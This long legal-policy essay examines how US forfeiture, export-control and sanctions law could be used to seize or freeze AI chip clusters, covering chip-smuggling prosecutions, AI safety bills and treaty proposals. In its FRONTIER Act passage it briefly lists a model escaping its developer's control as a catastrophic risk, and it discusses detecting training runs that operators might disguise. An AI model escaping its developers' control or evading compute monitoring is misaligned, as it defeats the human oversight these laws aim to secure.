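According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the containers held mobile classrooms for training Chinese aircrews to hunt submarines. The Test Flying Academy of South Africa (TFASA) had modelled the consoles on those in the Boeing P-8 Poseidon, a US patrol aircraft. In June 2023 the Commerce Department had put TFASA on its Entity List, so anyone sending it an item subject to the EAR needed a licence. TFASA replied on its website that it was "not reliant on US exports" and that its daily operations would not change.

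But the company was using American flight-simulator software. Between April 2022 and July 2024, its team spent $998.50 on eight purchases from one US supplier, including $719.90 after the listing. This was ordinary commercial software with few export restrictions, but after the listing TFASA needed a licence for it. The government alleges that the team then added US military data about the P-8, and that this brought the software under the much stricter controls on weapons and made the trainers "defense articles", the legal term for items on the US Munitions List.

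The complaint has four counts, and each could be enough to forfeit the containers:

1. **Money laundering, under section 981.** TFASA's team paid the US supplier from abroad, allegedly to promote smuggling and illegal arms exports. The government says the trainers were involved in these transactions.
2. **Proceeds, also under section 981.** The government says the trainers are, or come from, the proceeds of the same offences.
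3. **Illegal arms exports, under section 401 and the arms regulations.** These provisions cover defence articles that someone has exported illegally, or intends to.
4. **Illegal exports, under section 1595a(d).** The government says that someone exported the trainers from the United States illegally, or used them to facilitate an illegal export.

The complaint also mentions section 4820(j) in its opening pages, but none of the four counts relies on it. The case may therefore end without a ruling on whether that subsection alone can support a forfeiture.

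The government's case is weakest on the connection between the trainers and the United States. TFASA built the trainers in South Africa and shipped them from there. The American export was the software, and the government's own analysis found that someone had removed it from the computers before the containers left. A claimant could argue that only the software is forfeitable, if the government can find it, and not the two containers. On the money-laundering count, the claimant could say that a $350 payment for software involved only the software. The government would answer that the team bought the software to build the trainers, and that the trainers would not exist in the same form without it.

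An AI cluster would be harder to forfeit on these grounds. The munitions list covers anti-submarine trainers, but ordinary AI chips fall under the commercial export rules, so prosecutors could not use the arms-export parts of the complaint. They would have to rely on smuggling, which means finding something that had left the United States. That would be easy if the chips themselves had left the country. If the chips had come straight from Taiwan, prosecutors might look for American software on the servers, as they did here. If the courts accept that theory, a developer on the Entity List could put a foreign-built cluster at risk by buying a cheap American software licence for it.

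The government brought the case in Washington because TFASA had failed to get licences there. Under federal law, it can file a forfeiture case where any of the "acts or omissions" behind the forfeiture happened, and the Commerce and State Departments handle licences in the capital. Almost anyone who ignores US licensing rules will have made the same omission, so if the court accepts this argument, the government could bring most export forfeitures in Washington, even where the goods, owner and transaction had no other connection with the city.

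The argument about Washington does not explain how the US government obtained the containers. They left South Africa around 29 September 2024 on a ship belonging to COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping company. The shipping document described them as containers "converted into classrooms". US authorities took possession of them when they reached Singapore on about 27 October. The complaint calls the possession "lawful" but does not give the legal basis or explain what Singapore did. The containers left for the United States in December and arrived on about 7 January 2025.

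By the time the government filed its forfeiture complaint on 15 January 2026, more than a year later, the containers were already in the United States. The case shows how the government might forfeit a foreign company's hardware after bringing it into the country, but not that a Washington court can take control of a cluster in Singapore. No court seems to have ruled on the complaint yet, so the government's theories remain allegations.

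### What agents have taken in the chip cases

In the chip cases, prosecutors have mostly charged people instead of filing forfeiture suits against the hardware. In December 2026, EconoTimes counted five such prosecutions and 14 defendants.

In one case, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho and three others in November 2025. They say the group used a company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any real estate, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four shipments. The first two took 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

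The indictment seeks forfeiture of the 50 H200s as items that the defendants intended to export illegally. That wording closely follows section 4819, so the forfeiture is criminal and depends on a conviction. The 400 A100s are in China, where a US forfeiture order would have little effect.

Operation Gatekeeper produced a much larger seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says in its headline that agents seized more than $50 million in chips, but the text gives that figure for "Nvidia technologies and cash". Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. He and his company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in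 China.

Fox describes how agents got some of the hardware. In May 2025 an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Other new labels described the goods as an "Adapter Group". BIS agents removed the goods. People involved in the shipment, who thought the undercover agent had stolen them, sent six inspectors to check the boxes and then paid $1 million into a bank account that the government had set up. BIS formally detained the goods the next day, when three trucks arrived to collect them.

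The agents had stopped about $30.3 million of hardware before export. It included 91 boards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips, along with older A100 boards and complete servers. A lawyer for a company registered in Colorado had claimed the goods, so BIS sent him a detention notice. Fox says that Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, then helped prepare a false story for BIS to try to get the hardware back. Prosecutors have charged Yuan and another man, Fanyue Gong, and both have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported.

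BIS took custody of this hardware, but the department's announcement does not name a forfeiture statute. Since the hardware was still in a US warehouse and apparently bound for China, sections 4820, 401 and 1595a(d) could all apply. The Wire China noted that, on the day the department announced the operation, the government said it would allow exports to China of the same model as many of the smuggled chips. That makes it harder to argue that the chips were too dangerous for China to have, though it does not excuse an earlier export without a licence.

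In October 2026 prosecutors announced their case against Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The figure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) is the value of the servers he allegedly smuggled to China, not of anything agents had seized. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) mentions no recovered servers. The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024 through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui arranged to ship one order of 27 servers, costing about $7.6 million, from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. His company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. If the servers are in China, that money may be a more realistic target for forfeiture than the hardware.

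In the Super Micro case, too, which concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers, the authorities have reportedly frozen money. According to EconoTimes, two of the accounts in the case, at Taishin Bank, are frozen, and a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

None of the seizures reported in these cases involved a running AI cluster. Agents found the New Jersey hardware in boxes, and in Florida they stopped the last two shipments before the chips reached China. This is probably because the clearest offence under export law happens when hardware crosses a border. Before that, the hardware is usually in a warehouse or a crate, and by the time somebody switches it on, it may be in a country where US agents cannot take it. US agents could reach a cluster running in Virginia, but its owner may not have exported anything.

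### Case A: the crate at the port

The crate in case A is forfeitable under sections 401 and 1595a(d) because the shipper is trying to export controlled chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. If Commerce officers seize the crate, the government can add a claim under section 4820. It could also add a money-laundering claim if the developer had paid for the chips from abroad. The developer's absence does not affect any of these claims.

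Prosecutors would still have to prove that the shipment was illegal. They could open the crate to identify the chips and check BIS records for a licence. The false description of the goods would help show that the shipper knew there was a problem. The hardest part might be proving who the real buyer was, especially if the paperwork named a customer in a country to which the chips could be exported without a licence. EconoTimes reported that in one Los Angeles case, the documents gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left.

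A change the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 would make that easier. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. If the crate in case A were going to a Malaysian front company without a licence, prosecutors could then show that the shipment was illegal without tracing it to China.

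Prosecutors may never have to prove any of this if the shell company decides that filing a claim is too risky.

The result might be different if the same chips were going to a data centre in Virginia. The developer could own them and use them from abroad, and the statutes on illegal shipments would not clearly apply because the chips would never leave the state. A separate rule from November 2026 deals with remote access.

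## Whether AI safety rules can be enforced by forfeiture

Suppose nobody smuggled the chips in case B, but the developer trains a powerful model on them without the safety tests the law requires. Export law is little help, because nothing has crossed a border. The government could take the cluster only if a safety law made hardware forfeitable.

No law seems to authorise forfeiture for breaching an AI safety rule. Existing AI safety laws rely on fines and orders to companies. So do the main bills in Congress, judging by their sponsors' summaries and press accounts. A forfeiture for a safety breach in case B would therefore fail on the second premise, even though officers could easily find the machines and a court would have power over them. Congress could pass such a law, and older statutes on drugs, radio and nuclear material offer some models.

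### What the safety laws act on

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Target | Main remedies | Seizure of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Companies, and the models and systems they offer | Fines, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Not the servers used for training |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers | Civil penalties | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Developers | Civil penalties | None |
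| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers and models | Civil penalties, blocked releases, emergency halts | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | Models, through approval before release | Refusal of approval | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | July text in committee, revised version since | Developers and models | July text: fines, emergency orders, prison | None in the sponsor's summary of the July text |

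The EU AI Act has the strongest remedies of the laws in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Most providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a model there, which gives regulators somebody to contact. But a developer willing to ignore a fine may not appoint a representative either.

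The one power EU regulators have that can affect physical objects comes from general product-safety rules, which also apply to AI systems and let regulators order a company to destroy a dangerous product or make it inoperable. This might cover a robot with an unsafe AI controller, but not the data centre where the controller was trained, because the data centre is not the product on sale. If a developer trained a model in a European data centre and never offered it in Europe, most of the AI Act would not apply.

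The state laws are milder. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

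The three main federal bills are more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to a statement in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

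The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating hardware. Under it, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". These inputs include compute, so CAISI might cap how much a company could use for a training run. If a developer exceeded the cap, the extra chips would be an obvious target for forfeiture, but Hashim and colleagues mention no clause that would allow it.

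Other proposals also target companies. A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would punish noncompliance with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

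### Orders that somebody has to obey

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how an emergency order might work against an offshore developer. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

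The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. In urgent cases the developer would get no advance warning. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

These measures work well against a company with offices in California. But the order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, which could take time if the developer has no office or staff in the country. Its managers can avoid prison by staying abroad, and the daily penalties may go unpaid.

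The government might do better to focus on the colocation company. An emergency order would also bind anyone who had "actual notice" of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. If the colocation company kept powering the servers after receiving a copy, the government could argue that it was helping the developer break the order. The company might reply that supplying floor space and electricity is not participation in AI development. But it has money and staff in Virginia, so it might well switch off the machines rather than test that argument in court.

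The same section could also obstruct a forfeiture. Federal officials could restrict a frontier developer's work on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8, or under another law that expressly refers to it. If officers seized the cluster under export law largely because they feared what the developer was building, the developer could sue in Washington and argue that the seizure was unenforceable. If the revised bill keeps this rule, a compute-forfeiture clause would need to expressly refer to section 8.

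On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department did not have to seize any chips, because Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose by disobeying, but an offshore developer could ignore the same order.

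### Drugs, transmitters and plutonium

Congress has let regulators take objects in several other fields. In each, the statute identifies something about the object, or about how someone used it, that justifies taking it.

Section 334 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the government seize food, drugs and medical devices that are adulterated or misbranded. The case is in rem and follows admiralty procedure as closely as possible. The section also covers new drugs that lack the required approval, even if they are harmless and effective. The goods are unlawful because of their condition or because nobody has shown that they are safe enough to sell.

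The closest AI equivalent of an unapproved drug is an unapproved model. If the MONITOR Act became law, Congress could copy section 334 and make unapproved models forfeitable. That would achieve little against an offshore developer, which could keep another copy of the model abroad. The chips are more like the machines in a drug factory, which section 334 generally doesn't cover. It makes an exception for punches, dies, plates and other things used to make counterfeit drugs. So Congress can make production equipment forfeitable, but in that section it did so expressly and only for a narrow kind of fraud.

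Section 334 also has a useful alternative to permanent loss, which lets a court return condemned goods to an owner who posts a bond and agrees to bring them into compliance under supervision. A court could similarly return AI servers to a developer that agreed to run the missing safety tests.

Unlicensed radio transmitters are a better comparison with chips. Section 510 of Title 47 allows the forfeiture of electronic and radio-frequency devices that someone uses or possesses "with willful and knowing intent" to violate certain radio rules. A licensed station could legally use the same transmitter that a pirate station loses. The transmitter is forfeitable because of how someone uses it or means to use it, and the same could be true of a chip.

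The comparison has two weaknesses, however. First, a radio inspector can pick up an illegal broadcast from the street and trace it to an antenna, while an illegal training run gives little outward sign of what it is. Second, seizing a transmitter stops the interference because the transmitter causes it, but a model can still do harm elsewhere after the chips that helped produce it are seized.

Nuclear material is at the other extreme. When the government revokes a licence under the Atomic Energy Act, it may immediately retake the plutonium or enriched uranium that the licensee holds. In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, it can do so before the usual administrative procedures. This differs from ordinary forfeiture because private holders know from the start that their rights are limited. The federal government owned all such material until 1964, and private holders still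 receive it under licences that reserve the right to take it back.

The government can justify this rule because plutonium is dangerous even if its holder has good intentions. The danger of an Nvidia H100 depends more on its use, since the same chip can train a model that helps to design weapons or run a weather forecast. Congress could still attach a right of recapture to future sales of large clusters, so that buyers and lenders would know about it in advance. If it imposed the same condition on chips that people already owned, the owners would probably demand compensation.

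A general-purpose chip is therefore not unlawful or dangerous in itself. Its use can be unlawful, as with the transmitter, but the government would have to prove how the operator used it. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, from data such as power use, network traffic and processor activity. Those results came from cooperative cloud environments, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would prove only that the cluster was training an AI system, which is usually legal.

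### What a compute-forfeiture clause would have to define

Legislators would first have to choose which offences can lead to forfeiture. A broad clause could cover any breach of a safety law, but then a developer might lose several thousand chips for publishing a report late. A narrower clause could apply only when a developer kept training or running a model after a government order to stop. That offence would be much easier to prove, because prosecutors would need the order and evidence that the developer knew about it and continued the work.

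Congress could also simply add the new offence to the list of crimes that support forfeiture under section 981, the money-laundering and proceeds statute. By itself, this would let the government take the profits of the offence, but not the chips used to commit it. A laundering claim might reach the chips, but only if prosecutors could connect them to a payment from abroad, and that connection is the weak point in the case of the South African containers.

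The clause would also need a threshold. US bills and state laws often use 10^26 operations, meaning the total calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules use 10^25, as Ansari notes. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the cluster in case B has 5,000 of them and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, it does roughly 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations a second. It would need 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, to reach the US threshold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need a little under five months.

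A developer could therefore stay below the threshold on any one cluster by splitting the work among several. The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by counting all the computing that goes into a model, including later modifications. But it would let regulators only raise the threshold, not lower it. That could become a serious flaw because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out, dangerous capabilities may come to require less compute.

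A threshold based on revenue would be worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier federal draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A company that spent heavily on training but had not yet sold anything could fall outside such a rule.

Prosecutors would then have to measure how much computing the chips had done. Regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures, according to Ansari. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. A secure meter built into the chip could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

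The definition of covered hardware could be simpler. The clause could identify powerful chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure that export rules use, so no new test would be needed. It should also list the servers and networking equipment that connect the chips, or claimants could argue that only the chips are forfeitable. It should probably leave out the building and the power supply, which may serve customers who have done nothing wrong.

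The hardware also needs a link to the offence. The "substantial connection" test in section 983 would apply by default, but Congress could more precisely require that the hardware performed a minimum share of the illegal training run, or cover only machines that kept working on the model after an order to stop. It would also have to decide whether to cover a cluster that only runs an illegally trained model. This matters because the machines that trained the model might be abroad, while others in Virginia run it for customers.

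Finally, the clause would have to deal with owners who did nothing wrong. Section 983 would give them an innocent-owner defence unless Congress exempted the new law, as it did for seizures under the food and drug laws. Such an exemption would put a chip leasing company at greater risk than the offshore developer. The radio statute offers owners some protection because it requires wilful intent, but it does not expressly say that the intent must be the owner's.

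### What the treaty proposals would do

Proposals for international agreements on AI emphasise controlling hardware more than confiscating it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a register of chip locations, and four included kill switches for chips. The comparison has no category for confiscation.

The strictest arrangement described draws on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. Every AI chip covered by the agreement would sit in a monitored facility. If inspectors could not verify what some of the hardware was doing, its operators would have to power it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. As a last resort, inspectors could shut down the whole facility. Any hidden chips they found would be monitored or dismantled.

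Most of these measures resemble a freeze more than a forfeiture, and even dismantling a cluster does not require the government to take ownership of it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal and sovereignty problems, so they do not discuss what rights the owner of a dismantled cluster would have. In the United States, Congress would probably still have to pass a statute before a court could order a forfeiture under a treaty like this.

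The proposals also depend on finding the hardware. According to the same paper, satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A colocation hall in Virginia would have customer records, but a small private site might escape notice. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a forfeiture clause could become less useful just as more developers become able to break the rules.

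### Whether Congress should pass such a clause

Supporters of forfeiture could start with the gap in case B, where the existing penalties depend on the developer paying a fine or obeying an order. If it does neither, the government may have no other punishment that affects it. Forfeiture would take away the developer's cluster and prevent it from moving the chips to another country after a temporary order expired.

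A clear statute might also be fairer than improvisation. Without one, officials frightened by a model may look for an export violation as an excuse to seize the hardware. A safety statute could require a written finding of danger, set a burden of proof and give the owner a hearing. Leasing companies and lenders would know which risks they were taking and could write their contracts accordingly.

Opponents could answer that the government doesn't need to own the chips to make them safe. In case B, the colocation company is a Virginia business that can cut the power today. Justice Story's argument from necessity loses its force if a judge can order the company to do so. That order would also leave the hardware available to its owner if the government turned out to be wrong.

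The government might well be wrong, especially if it had won by default and nobody had contested its evidence. Officials might also use a broad forfeiture clause against unpopular foreign companies whose models posed no unusual danger, and other countries could copy the clause and apply it to American companies' data centres.

The objection about power cuts is strong against a clause that would take hardware as the first response to a breach, but weaker if the developer has already ignored an order or moved its servers to another hall to avoid one. Congress could limit forfeiture to those situations, require proof that the developer knew about the order, and let a court return the hardware if the developer complied. Such a clause would rarely apply, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model the developer had already copied abroad. It would still give the government a way to punish a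 developer that keeps its machines in the United States but refuses to answer to American courts.

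## Freezing a working data centre before judgment

Forfeiture is slow. The US government won a judgment against the superyacht *Amadea* almost three years after seizing it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could reach the compute threshold in US bills in under five months, so a developer could finish training long before a court decided who owned the chips. To interrupt the training, the government has to freeze or seize the cluster at the start of the case.

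It has several ways to do that, but not all of them would stop the machines.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What the government must show | Speed and duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure warrant | A judge | Probable cause that the property is forfeitable | No notice; custody can last until judgment | Puts the property in government custody |
| Restraining order before a complaint | A judge | Probable cause, or a substantial probability of winning for a longer order | 14 days without notice, or 90 days after notice and a chance to be heard | Keeps the property available for forfeiture |
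| Temporary denial order | The Commerce Department | An imminent export violation | No notice; up to 180 days, renewable | Bars export dealings with the developer |
| Sanctions blocking | The president, usually through the Treasury | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property | Immediate, with no fixed end | Forbids almost all dealings in the property |
| Seizure of a building | A judge | Probable cause, normally after a hearing | Slower, except in an emergency | Takes control of the building |

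### Warrants and restraining orders

Prosecutors get a seizure warrant in the same way as a search warrant, under section 981 of the U.S. Code. The judge normally hears only from the government. Agents can then remove the property or seal it in place. Sealing would suit case B, where the 5,000 chips fill 625 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to unplug and truck away in one night. The warrant can come from any district where the government could file the forfeiture case. If the government is right that it can bring export forfeitures in Washington, a judge there could authorise a seizure in Virginia.

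A restraining order leaves the property with its owner. Section 983 of the U.S. Code allows three kinds. Once prosecutors have filed a forfeiture complaint, the court can restrain the property named in it. Before then, they can get a 90-day order if they notify the people who appear to have an interest in the property and give them a chance to be heard. They must show a substantial probability of winning, a risk that the property will otherwise disappear, and a need that outweighs the hardship to the owner. In an emergency, they can get an order without notice if they have probable cause and a reason to think that a warning would put the property out of reach. That order expires after 14 days unless the court extends it or the owner agrees to a longer one.

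All three orders exist to keep property available for forfeiture. A developer could obey an order not to move or sell its servers and still keep training on them. To stop the training, prosecutors would need the order to forbid use as well, and the developer could object that running a chip does not make it any less available. Once prosecutors file a complaint, Rule G of the supplemental rules lets the court prevent the use of property in a criminal offence. That would give them a better argument, but only if the computing itself is a crime.

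The court can also appoint a custodian or receiver. In case B, a receiver with technical staff could disconnect the developer and copy the logs before anyone erased them. The receiver might let harmless work continue, but someone would first have to determine which work was harmless.

An owner whose business depends on seized property can ask for it back while the case continues. The agency has 15 days to respond, and then the owner can go to a judge, who normally has 30 days to decide. This is unlikely to help an offshore developer, because the owner must have enough ties to the community to assure the court that the property will still be there at trial. The rule also does not apply if the owner would probably use the property to commit more crimes.

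### Are the racks part of the building?

The government has much less freedom to seize a building. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (Kennedy, 1993), federal agents had seized a man's house in Hawaii more than four years after police found drugs there. They had a warrant but gave him no warning. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government must give the owner notice and a hearing before such a seizure, except in an emergency. A house stays in place, so the government can usually protect its claim without taking possession.

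Congress later wrote a similar rule into section 985 of the U.S. Code. To seize a building without a hearing, prosecutors must show that milder measures, such as a restraining order or a bond, would not prevent its sale, destruction or continued unlawful use. But they can get a court's permission to enter the building and inventory it, which does not count as a seizure. That could help in case B, where investigators may not know which racks belong to the developer.

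The procedure therefore depends on the legal status of the racks. If the servers are movable goods, an ordinary warrant is enough. If they have become *fixtures*, meaning objects so attached to a building that the law treats them as part of it, the developer could demand a hearing first.

Virginia courts decide whether an object is a fixture by asking how firmly it is attached, whether it suits the building's particular use, and above all whether the person who installed it meant it to stay. A colocation customer's servers should count as movable, because they slide out on rails, the customer expects to replace them in a few years, and the contract normally lets the customer take them when it leaves. Pipes for liquid cooling and heavy electrical equipment are more likely to be fixtures. The answer could be less clear if the developer owned the building and had designed it around one system.

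Agents should still avoid padlocking the whole hall. Section 985 protects a building's occupants as well as its owner, and other customers would lose the use of machines that had nothing to do with the case.

### How long an owner can wait for a hearing

The owner of seized movable property may wait a long time to argue for its return. In 2019, Alabama police found marijuana in a car that Halima Culley had lent to her son. They kept the car for 20 months before a court accepted that she was an innocent owner. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Constitution entitles owners to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate early hearing on whether the government can keep the property in the meantime.

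Alabama filed its forfeiture complaint only ten days after taking Culley's car, and she let six months pass before answering it. Courts judge whether a hearing is timely by considering the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner objected, and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. In 1983 the Court accepted an 18-month wait before the government even filed a complaint over seized cash. Unlike cash, AI chips don't keep most of their value over 18 months, so a developer could argue that the same delay is much harsher for chips. However, the last factor has traditionally concerned harm to the owner's ability to defend the case, for example through lost evidence or witnesses.

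Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that much of modern forfeiture is constitutional. In a concurrence that Justice Thomas joined, he wrote that history might justify taking property first and holding a hearing later in admiralty, customs and revenue cases. One reason, which Thomas had given in *Leonard*, was that offenders were often beyond the reach of American courts. Gorsuch was far from sure that the practice was lawful in other kinds of cases, especially where the government could sue the wrongdoer.

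Like the history that Thomas described, this exception would cover a seizure for an export offence more easily than one for a safety breach. Gorsuch also pointed out that early forfeiture law often required officials to sue quickly and let owners recover their goods by posting a bond. If a majority adopted his view, the government might have to give the developer a faster hearing, or let it post a bond to recover its property, in order to seize first.

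Prosecutors can also delay a forfeiture case. Under section 981, a court must pause it if the government shows that exchanging evidence would harm a related criminal investigation. Because the managers are abroad and out of reach, such an investigation could stay open for years while the chips remain under seal.

### Denial orders and the Russian aircraft

The Commerce Department can act without a judge. Section 4820 of the U.S. Code lets its officers detain or seize controlled items and lets the department issue temporary denial orders. Under its regulations, a senior official can issue such an order without warning the company if the official finds it necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The company can appeal within the department, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court.

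US export orders can affect machines that US officers cannot seize, as the case of aircraft in Russia shows. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring licences to fly many aircraft into Russia. In March the Commerce Department published a list of about 100 planes, most of them Boeings, that had apparently gone there illegally. It warned that anyone who refuelled, repaired or supplied parts for them, even in Russia, could be breaking US export law. In April it issued denial orders against the airlines Aeroflot, Azur Air and UTair.

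The list identified planes that were already the subject of a violation, so that a mechanic in another country could not plead ignorance. The orders restricted exports to the airlines and servicing of the US-controlled items they held. Neither measure grounded the fleet. Aeroflot kept flying, and the department cited its later flights when renewing the order against it.

A denial order would be weaker against the cluster in case B. The standard wording forbids servicing the denied company's items if they have left the United States or are going to leave, so it does not clearly forbid a Virginia company from supplying power to chips that have stayed in Virginia. The order would still prevent the developer from receiving more US-controlled hardware abroad and serve as a warning to freight companies not to help it move the cluster out of the country. The aircraft precedent may be more useful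 for data centres overseas, although a server can run for a long time without the regular maintenance a plane needs.

### Blocking by sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president a broader power to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and must connect the blocking order to that emergency. The Treasury interprets "interest" broadly to include indirect interests, so a foreign developer's outright ownership of a cluster qualifies. Contracts and partial interests can qualify too.

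Blocking would probably stop the machines in case B faster than a lawsuit. The colocation company could not let the developer use, sell or remove the servers, and it could not keep providing services to the developer without Treasury permission. It would have to disconnect the servers at once or risk penalties. The president can also block property during an investigation, before the Treasury has decided whether to sanction the owner.

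The developer could sue, but courts usually defer to the president on national security. Blocking has no deadline by which the government must prove its case, so the cluster could stay frozen until the hardware was obsolete. The chips would still belong to the developer, because the president can take ownership under the Act only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

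Blocked chips also have to be stored. The Treasury's standard sanctions regulations make the owner responsible for the upkeep of blocked physical property and bar it from paying with blocked money. If the developer stopped paying, the colocation company would be left with racks that it could not rent out or throw away. The Treasury can free the space by authorising a sale of the chips and putting the proceeds in a blocked account.

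### What happened to the *Amadea*

Governments both froze and seized Russian-linked yachts after Russia invaded Ukraine, and many of the yachts are still in port. According to a Forbes article that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) republished in August 2026, 11 Western governments had frozen or seized at least 20 yachts, then worth about $4.3 billion. They had completed forfeiture of only four, and upkeep had cost about $390 million. *Tango*, held in Spain, had cost US taxpayers roughly $14 million, and the United States still had not sold it.

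The 106-metre yacht *Amadea* is the best-documented case of a seizure that ended in a sale. The US government believed that it belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under sanctions. Sanctions alone could not make the yacht forfeitable, so the government alleged that about $1.2 million in maintenance payments had violated them (AiSeek, *Ford O'Brien Landy petitions Supreme Court over $250 million yacht forfeiture rule*, 2026). Fijian authorities helped seize the yacht in spring 2022, and an American crew sailed it to San Diego. The government did not file its forfeiture suit until October 2023.

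The Maritime Executive (2024) reported that the yacht was by then costing about $600,000 a month, including $360,000 for the crew and $75,000 for generator fuel. Insurance brought the total to $743,750. Prosecutors asked to sell the yacht under Rule G, which allows a sale before judgment if the cost of keeping property is excessive or disproportionate to its value, or if there is other good cause.

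In *United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea*, Judge Dale Ho (2024) refused to let the government sell the yacht before judgment. He decided that an "excessive" cost is one higher than usual for that kind of property, and the government had offered no evidence of what other large yachts cost to keep. He was also reluctant to rely on upkeep costs that were "a small fraction of the value" of the yacht, as quoted in Jusufi (2024), *Motion to sell 106m arrested superyacht Amadea denied by US Courts*.

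Eduard Khudainatov, another Russian billionaire, said he owned the yacht. After a hearing, Ho concluded that Khudainatov was only a straw owner, holding title for someone else, and ordered the forfeiture in March 2025. *United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea* (Ho, 2025) states that the government had spent about $32 million by that summer. Bidding closed on 10 September, as Marine Industry News reported, and the yacht sold for $187 million. *Yachts russes saisis* (Hessoun, 2026) puts the final upkeep bill at $36 million and the price at 37 per cent below the yacht's pre-war value. If Ho had allowed a sale in June 2024, the government could have saved about 15 months of upkeep, or 15 × $743,750 = $11.2 million.

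An appeals court upheld the forfeiture on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russian Billionaire Can’t Scuttle $300 Million Yacht Forfeiture* (2026). Khudainatov's lawyers have since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether legal title alone entitles someone to contest a forfeiture. The answer would matter to a developer that put its chips in a friendly company's name.

### What idle chips would cost

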